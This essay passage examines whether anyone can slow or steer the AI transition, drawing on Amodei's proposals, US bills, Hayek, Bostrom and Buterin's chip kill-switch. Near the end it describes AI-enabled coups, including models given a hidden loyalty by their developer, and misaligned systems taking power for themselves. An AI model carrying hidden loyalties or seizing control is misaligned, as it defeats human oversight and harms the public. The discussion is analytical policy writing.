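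The OhmyNews piece also suggests that Amodei wants everyone to slow down because Google is catching up. But he first called for pacing before Google announced Gemini 4, so Google's progress can't be the whole explanation.

Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the research organisation LawAI, makes almost the opposite complaint. He agrees with much of Amodei's second essay but says Anthropic has supported only one federal bill, an industry draft from October. That draft would have overridden some state laws and let the government block dangerous models only when catastrophic harm was imminent. Amodei now says a federal law should set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. Bullock predicts that Anthropic will keep opposing strong laws in practice. As a fair test, he proposes that someone write the bill Amodei describes and ask the company whether it supports it.

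Sacks and Bullock could both be right, because a law can cover many companies and still require little of the biggest ones. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project fear a similar outcome from Amodei's plan. They argue that nobody can reliably tell which dangers a model will pose, so judging models one by one could give companies official approval while they carry on building dangerous systems.

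Amodei rejects a complete halt as "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes AI can be built safely. He promises that Anthropic would stop if it changed its mind about safety. Mowshowitz says Amodei doesn't explain why he believes safe AI is possible or how he would find out if he were wrong. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. Amodei's reasons about benefits and safety would count against even a universal pause.

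The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would go much further. It would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal regulations were in place. Sanders says a driver heading for a cliff should brake, not just ease off the accelerator. The pause would answer Yoon's complaint that waiting periods still allow rapid acceleration, but the bill alone would not stop a foreign developer from catching up.

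### Who changed the course?

The companies' pauses count as steering only for their own models. To steer the transition as a whole, a company has to get other developers to change their behavior in roughly the way it intended.

Of the attempts to slow AI in 2026, Amodei's commitment to embedded evaluators comes closest to achieving its aim. Altman matched it, and Amodei notes that the White House accord then advocated similar steps across the industry. OpenAI had its own reasons to accept more scrutiny after the Hugging Face attack, so Amodei may have hastened a change that would have come anyway. But two companies are now letting in outside evaluators, as he wanted.

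Amodei calls this kind of influence a "race to the top". When people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then usually become more interested in the practice. Recruits and customers can plausibly spread practices that are easy to adopt, but they have less power to spread one like Anthropic's six-week delay, because a rival that copied it would also risk losing customers. Amodei has therefore had some influence over how companies are supervised, but there is little sign that he has slowed his rivals.

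An accident seems to have done more to slow AI than the deliberate efforts did. The August pauses followed the Hugging Face attack, which was also one of Amodei's two reasons for proposing to slow down. OpenAI's longer pause followed another incident. Anthropic's November delay is a partial exception because no new incident set it off, but it came after months of alarm about the earlier ones. People may therefore slow AI development mainly in response to damage they have already seen, which helps little against a danger whose first clear sign is irreversible harm.

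The US government could probably have done much more. Researchers at the AI Futures Project think it could already require American companies to slow down "with essentially no further preparation". Instead of ordering a slowdown, it could also permit companies to agree among themselves to limit the pace. Amodei says some of these agreements are legally difficult without government support, since the law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back production. The government neither required a slowdown nor permitted such an agreement in 2026, so that year's events are not evidence that a determined American government would fail to slow AI.

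The Democrats' sweeping victories in the November midterm elections made safety legislation more likely, according to The Business Times. But President Trump can veto a bill, and overriding him takes a two-thirds majority in both houses. Unless many Republicans join the Democrats, Congress can require American companies to slow down only if he agrees.

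## Whether a process that no one steers must end badly

If the US government won't slow AI development and each company can slow only its own, the transition may go ahead without anyone steering it. That is alarming only if outcomes nobody chose tend to be bad for people. This claim is the last step of the argument. AI Impacts notes that deliberate steering may not matter much to whether civilisations survive. An AI researcher who replied to AI Impacts on the forum LessWrong doubts that people ever controlled the future, and sees "a weird mess of conflicting incentives" instead.

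History partly supports these doubts. The inventors and mill owners of the Industrial Revolution wanted to make cloth more cheaply and pump water out of coal mines. None of them planned an industrial society, yet world life expectancy has since risen from about 30 years to more than 70.

Farming spread even though early farmers were more malnourished and had more diseases than hunter-gatherers. As Assadi recounts in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, farmers got more food from a given area, so their communities grew larger and tended to win fights over land. Over thousands of years, nearly everyone became a farmer. Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. He leaves open how good or bad such a future would be.

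A mill owner beat competitors by making cloth that people wanted to buy, whereas a farming community beat its rivals by raising more fighters, even if they ate badly.

### Hayek's case for orders that nobody designed

In the 1964 essay *Hayek on Kinds of Order in Society*, the economist Friedrich Hayek describes a kind of order that results from human action although nobody arranged its parts. Liberty Fund's *The Best of the OLL #18* lists language, morals, law, writing and money among his examples.

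Prices are his best-known case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Friedrich Hayek* quotes his example of tin. If a source of tin dries up or somebody finds a new use for it, the price rises, and manufacturers everywhere use less without needing to know why. A central planner would first have to collect all the relevant knowledge. Some of that knowledge doesn't exist until people trade, so a more powerful computer wouldn't solve the problem. A family may not know how much it would pay for a tin roof until it has to choose between the roof and something else. Even a superintelligent planner would face this problem unless it could predict people's choices better than they can.

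Hayek thought markets work because people who make mistakes lose money and change course, while officials who spend other people's money have more reason to hide a mistake than to correct it. He didn't claim that markets are perfectly efficient, and their advantage in correcting mistakes depends on people who cause harm having to pay for it, or on the people they harm being able to stop them.

During the Industrial Revolution, competition benefited people who could influence it as buyers, workers or voters, but it could be disastrous for people who couldn't. Workers in British mills could strike and protest, and in 1847 Parliament limited the working day of women and teenagers in textile factories to ten hours. But the enslaved people in the American South who grew most of the cotton for those mills could not quit, vote or take their business elsewhere. Demand for cheap cloth made slavery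 more profitable, and by 1860 almost four million people were enslaved there.

### What AI could change

AI could reduce this influence for most people. If one company's AI agent buys software from another company's agent, a product can spread even if no person likes it. Workers who object to a policy have less power once institutions no longer need their labour.

The harm may also fall on people who never dealt with the company responsible. Australians worried about the Medicare breach couldn't punish OpenAI by cancelling their subscriptions if they weren't customers. But their government could press OpenAI to do better, so people can still respond through politics.

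People also have to survive their mistakes to learn from them. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks no one has drawn a black ball yet because of luck rather than careful policy.

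A long run of harmless inventions is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because a civilisation destroyed by an invention would have left no one to record it. If 100 major inventions had each carried a 3% chance of destroying civilisation, humanity would still have had about a 5% chance of surviving them all. At the same odds, the next 20 would carry a 46% chance of disaster. Most inventions obviously carried no such risk, and nobody knows the odds for the next ones.

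Assadi gives two more reasons why recent history may be misleading. People are now rich enough to make choices that put them at a competitive disadvantage, such as restricting nuclear power. Technology has also changed too quickly for competition to eliminate uncompetitive practices. Both could change if growth stopped. Competition might eliminate less competitive AI agents even without such a slowdown, because companies can copy and replace agents within weeks.

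### Are good futures rare?

An unsteered process would be more likely to end badly if only a small share of possible futures were good. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) call a near-best future "eutopia" and argue that it is a narrow target. One reason they give is that a future's value may be the product of several factors, so a serious failure in one would greatly reduce the value of the whole, even if the others went well.

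One could score a future between 0 and 1 on each of five factors, such as freedom, health and the treatment of animals. If the scores are random and independent, their average has a 50% chance of being above one half, but their product has a chance of less than one in a thousand. Whether good futures are rare therefore depends heavily on whether success in one respect can make up for failure in another, and philosophers disagree about that.

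*No Easy Eutopia*'s companion summary, *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, compares reaching eutopia to sailing to an island. A crew may arrive because the island is large or because the crew navigates well. An unsteered society has no navigator, so its chances depend more on the size of the island. But missing the island need not be a disaster. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse warns against assuming that a future worth only a tiny fraction of the best one would be barren. Even today's world with all harm and pain removed might be such a future. The argument therefore suggests that an unsteered future would fall far short of the best, but not that most people would regret living in it.

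A more pessimistic version of the argument is that people might not survive, because they need food, clean air and a narrow range of temperatures, and most ways of covering the Earth with machines would provide none of these. But the result of an unsteered process wouldn't be a random pick from all possible futures, because the process starts from a world of farms and hospitals and changes it step by step, while billions of people try to buy food and stay healthy.

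A simple model shows how strong that human influence has to be. Let *x* be how far the economy has moved from what people want. Each year, human choices remove a fraction *k* of that distance, competition adds a steady push *m*, and chance adds a random step in either direction:

*x* next year = (1 − *k*) · *x* + *m* + a random step

The table shows the long-run results when a typical random step is 1 unit.

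| Share of the distance that people correct each year | Typical distance from random steps alone | Average distance with a steady push of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.3 | 5 |
| 1% | 7.1 | 50 |
| None | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

In the model, even a weak correction stops random changes from moving the economy very far. A steady push is more dangerous, because cutting the correction to a tenth of its strength lets the economy end up ten times as far from where it started. The units are arbitrary, but the model shows that the premise holds only if competition keeps pushing in a direction people dislike while their ability to correct it fades. The rarity of good futures is not enough to support it.

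Even if machines did all the work, human demand could remain a strong limit for a long time on how far an economy drifts from what people want. A chip maker sells to a data centre, which sells to a software company, which sells to a supermarket, which sells food to people. As long as only people and their organisations can own property, they also receive the profits and can spend them on things people want.

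Military competition is a serious exception. A government buys weapons because its rivals have them, whether or not its citizens like the result. In the Second World War, the United States devoted around 40% of its output to the military. If AI let armies grow without recruits, states might devote even more to competing with one another, much as the early farmers competed for land.

Competition can also change what people want. Assadi imagines future digital minds that are copied and modified to be better at their jobs, until their goals no longer resemble those of the people who made them. If such minds became the main decision-makers, demand would no longer be human and so could not keep the economy close to human interests. A later decision to stop competing would come too late to restore the original aims.

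### The danger of giving one actor control

Assadi names three conditions that could stop competition from deciding the future: a world government, strong cooperation among many actors, or a defensive advantage so large that communities could ignore their rivals. Suppose, for illustration, that the chances are 20% for a world government, 30% for cooperation if there is none, and 20% for defensive advantage if both fail. The chance that all three fail is then 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 45%. If nothing else could stop competition, the chance that humanity fails to choose its future would be at least that high. Anyone who dismisses this possibility would need to be very confident that at least one of the conditions will hold.

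Bostrom makes the case for strong central control. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps advancing, it will eventually produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world becomes much better at policing and global governance. In one kind of vulnerable world, powerful states have an incentive to do something catastrophic. In another, huge numbers of people each do a little damage that adds up to a catastrophe. He suspects that half the world's population might do such damage to save less than 1% of their annual income.

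The remedy depends on the danger. If anyone could make a weapon that kills millions, governments might have to watch everybody all the time. Bostrom imagines a "freedom tag", worn around the neck, that sends video and sound to a computer for analysis. He estimates that monitoring everyone in the world this way would cost about $140 per person a year, or less than 1% of world output. Damage that builds up slowly requires less intrusion, because governments can penalise offenders afterwards and tolerate a few who escape.

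Bostrom doesn't conclude that governments should build such a system. He warns that it could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government would be a "single point of failure", since a bad regime might never allow anyone to try an alternative. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way, and warns against relying too much on governance.

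*AI-enabled coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how AI could make it easier to seize such power. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to him personally. The head of an AI company could give its models a hidden loyalty that they would keep after the army adopted them. Or a small group could keep the most capable systems for itself and use them to plan a coup. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power* presents this as reversing an effect of industrialisation, which helped democracy because states needed educated citizens.

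Measures that slow AI could increase this danger if they left only one developer with powerful models, or reduce it if they came with outside audits and gave several institutions access to the same capabilities. The number of developers matters less here than whether anyone can check and oppose the most powerful one.

Someone who used AI to seize power might still not control the transition. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argues that the plotters would have to trust AI systems to carry out the takeover and couldn't easily use people to supervise them. Misaligned systems could then take power for themselves.

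### Defence without a central authority

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposes building technologies that make defence easier than attack. The title of his *d/acc* (2025) stands for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". His examples include better indoor air filters against pandemics, more secure software and tools that help people check information. These protect people without requiring them to trust whoever is in charge. He thinks central authorities are often dangerous themselves, and mentions that the World Health Organization was slow to acknowledge that Covid spreads through the air.

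Bostrom also wants protective technologies to come before the dangerous ones, so the two disagree mainly about how much central power is needed. Protective technologies might not be enough by themselves, because some weapons may be much easier to build than to stop. They also do little to prevent people from voluntarily handing over decisions to AI.

Buterin found especially convincing the criticism that there isn't time to build all these defences if superintelligence is only a few years away. He therefore considers making people legally liable for damage caused by AI. Liability could extend to the owners of equipment that an AI system takes over to cause a catastrophe, which would give them a reason to secure their equipment. He admits that this wouldn't restrain armies, which he thinks are the most likely to cause a disaster with superintelligence.

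If liability proved too weak, he would support a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years. Large AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies all signed a permission each week. The permission would cover every chip or none, so the bodies couldn't shut down one country's chips and leave another's running. If software efficiency kept tripling every year, developers would need about two years to make up for a 90% cut, so the cut could hold back training for roughly as long as he proposes. But any of the three bodies could cause enormous economic damage by refusing to sign.

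### Setting limits instead of steering

Buterin's switch would let its holders pause AI development, but not decide where it goes next. Setting such a limit is a weaker aim than steering continuously. A building code similarly forbids wiring that is likely to cause a fire without telling people what kind of house to build.

Hayek's view of markets leaves room for such limits. He wanted the law to provide stable conditions in which people could pursue their own plans. Servant (2018), in *Spontaneous Growth, Use of Reason, and Constitutional Design*, argues that Hayek was consistent in wanting both institutions that grow spontaneously and a constitution that people design. Bostrom's argument, too, supports only the power to prevent the very worst outcomes, and doesn't require states to cooperate on everything else.

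Setting limits takes less knowledge and agreement than planning the future. Governments that disagree about religion, equality and economic growth can still agree that nobody should release a deadly virus. William MacAskill proposes a positive aim, "viatopia", that is almost as modest. The *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* describes it as a temporary state from which society can guide itself towards a near-best future. To reach viatopia, people would have to avoid irreversible mistakes, but they wouldn't have to agree in advance on what the best future is.

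This weaker aim avoids part of the argument about speed, because governments can set limits in advance and would have to revise them less often than a detailed plan. Opacity is still a problem for any rule that depends on what a model might do, and a rule based only on the number of chips would gradually become less effective as software improved.

Limits are harder to apply to a gradual loss of human influence, because no single decision to buy an AI system or dismiss a worker crosses an obvious line. A law could still reserve some powers for people, such as voting, owning property and commanding the army and police. It would be easier for inspectors to check who formally held these powers than to judge whether people still understood the advice they acted on.

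Competition threatens these limits just as it threatened the distributors' checks on their contracts. A country that makes its army wait for human orders may fear losing to one that doesn't. Rivals would therefore have to accept the same limits and be able to verify each other's compliance, but they wouldn't have to agree on what kind of society AI should help build.
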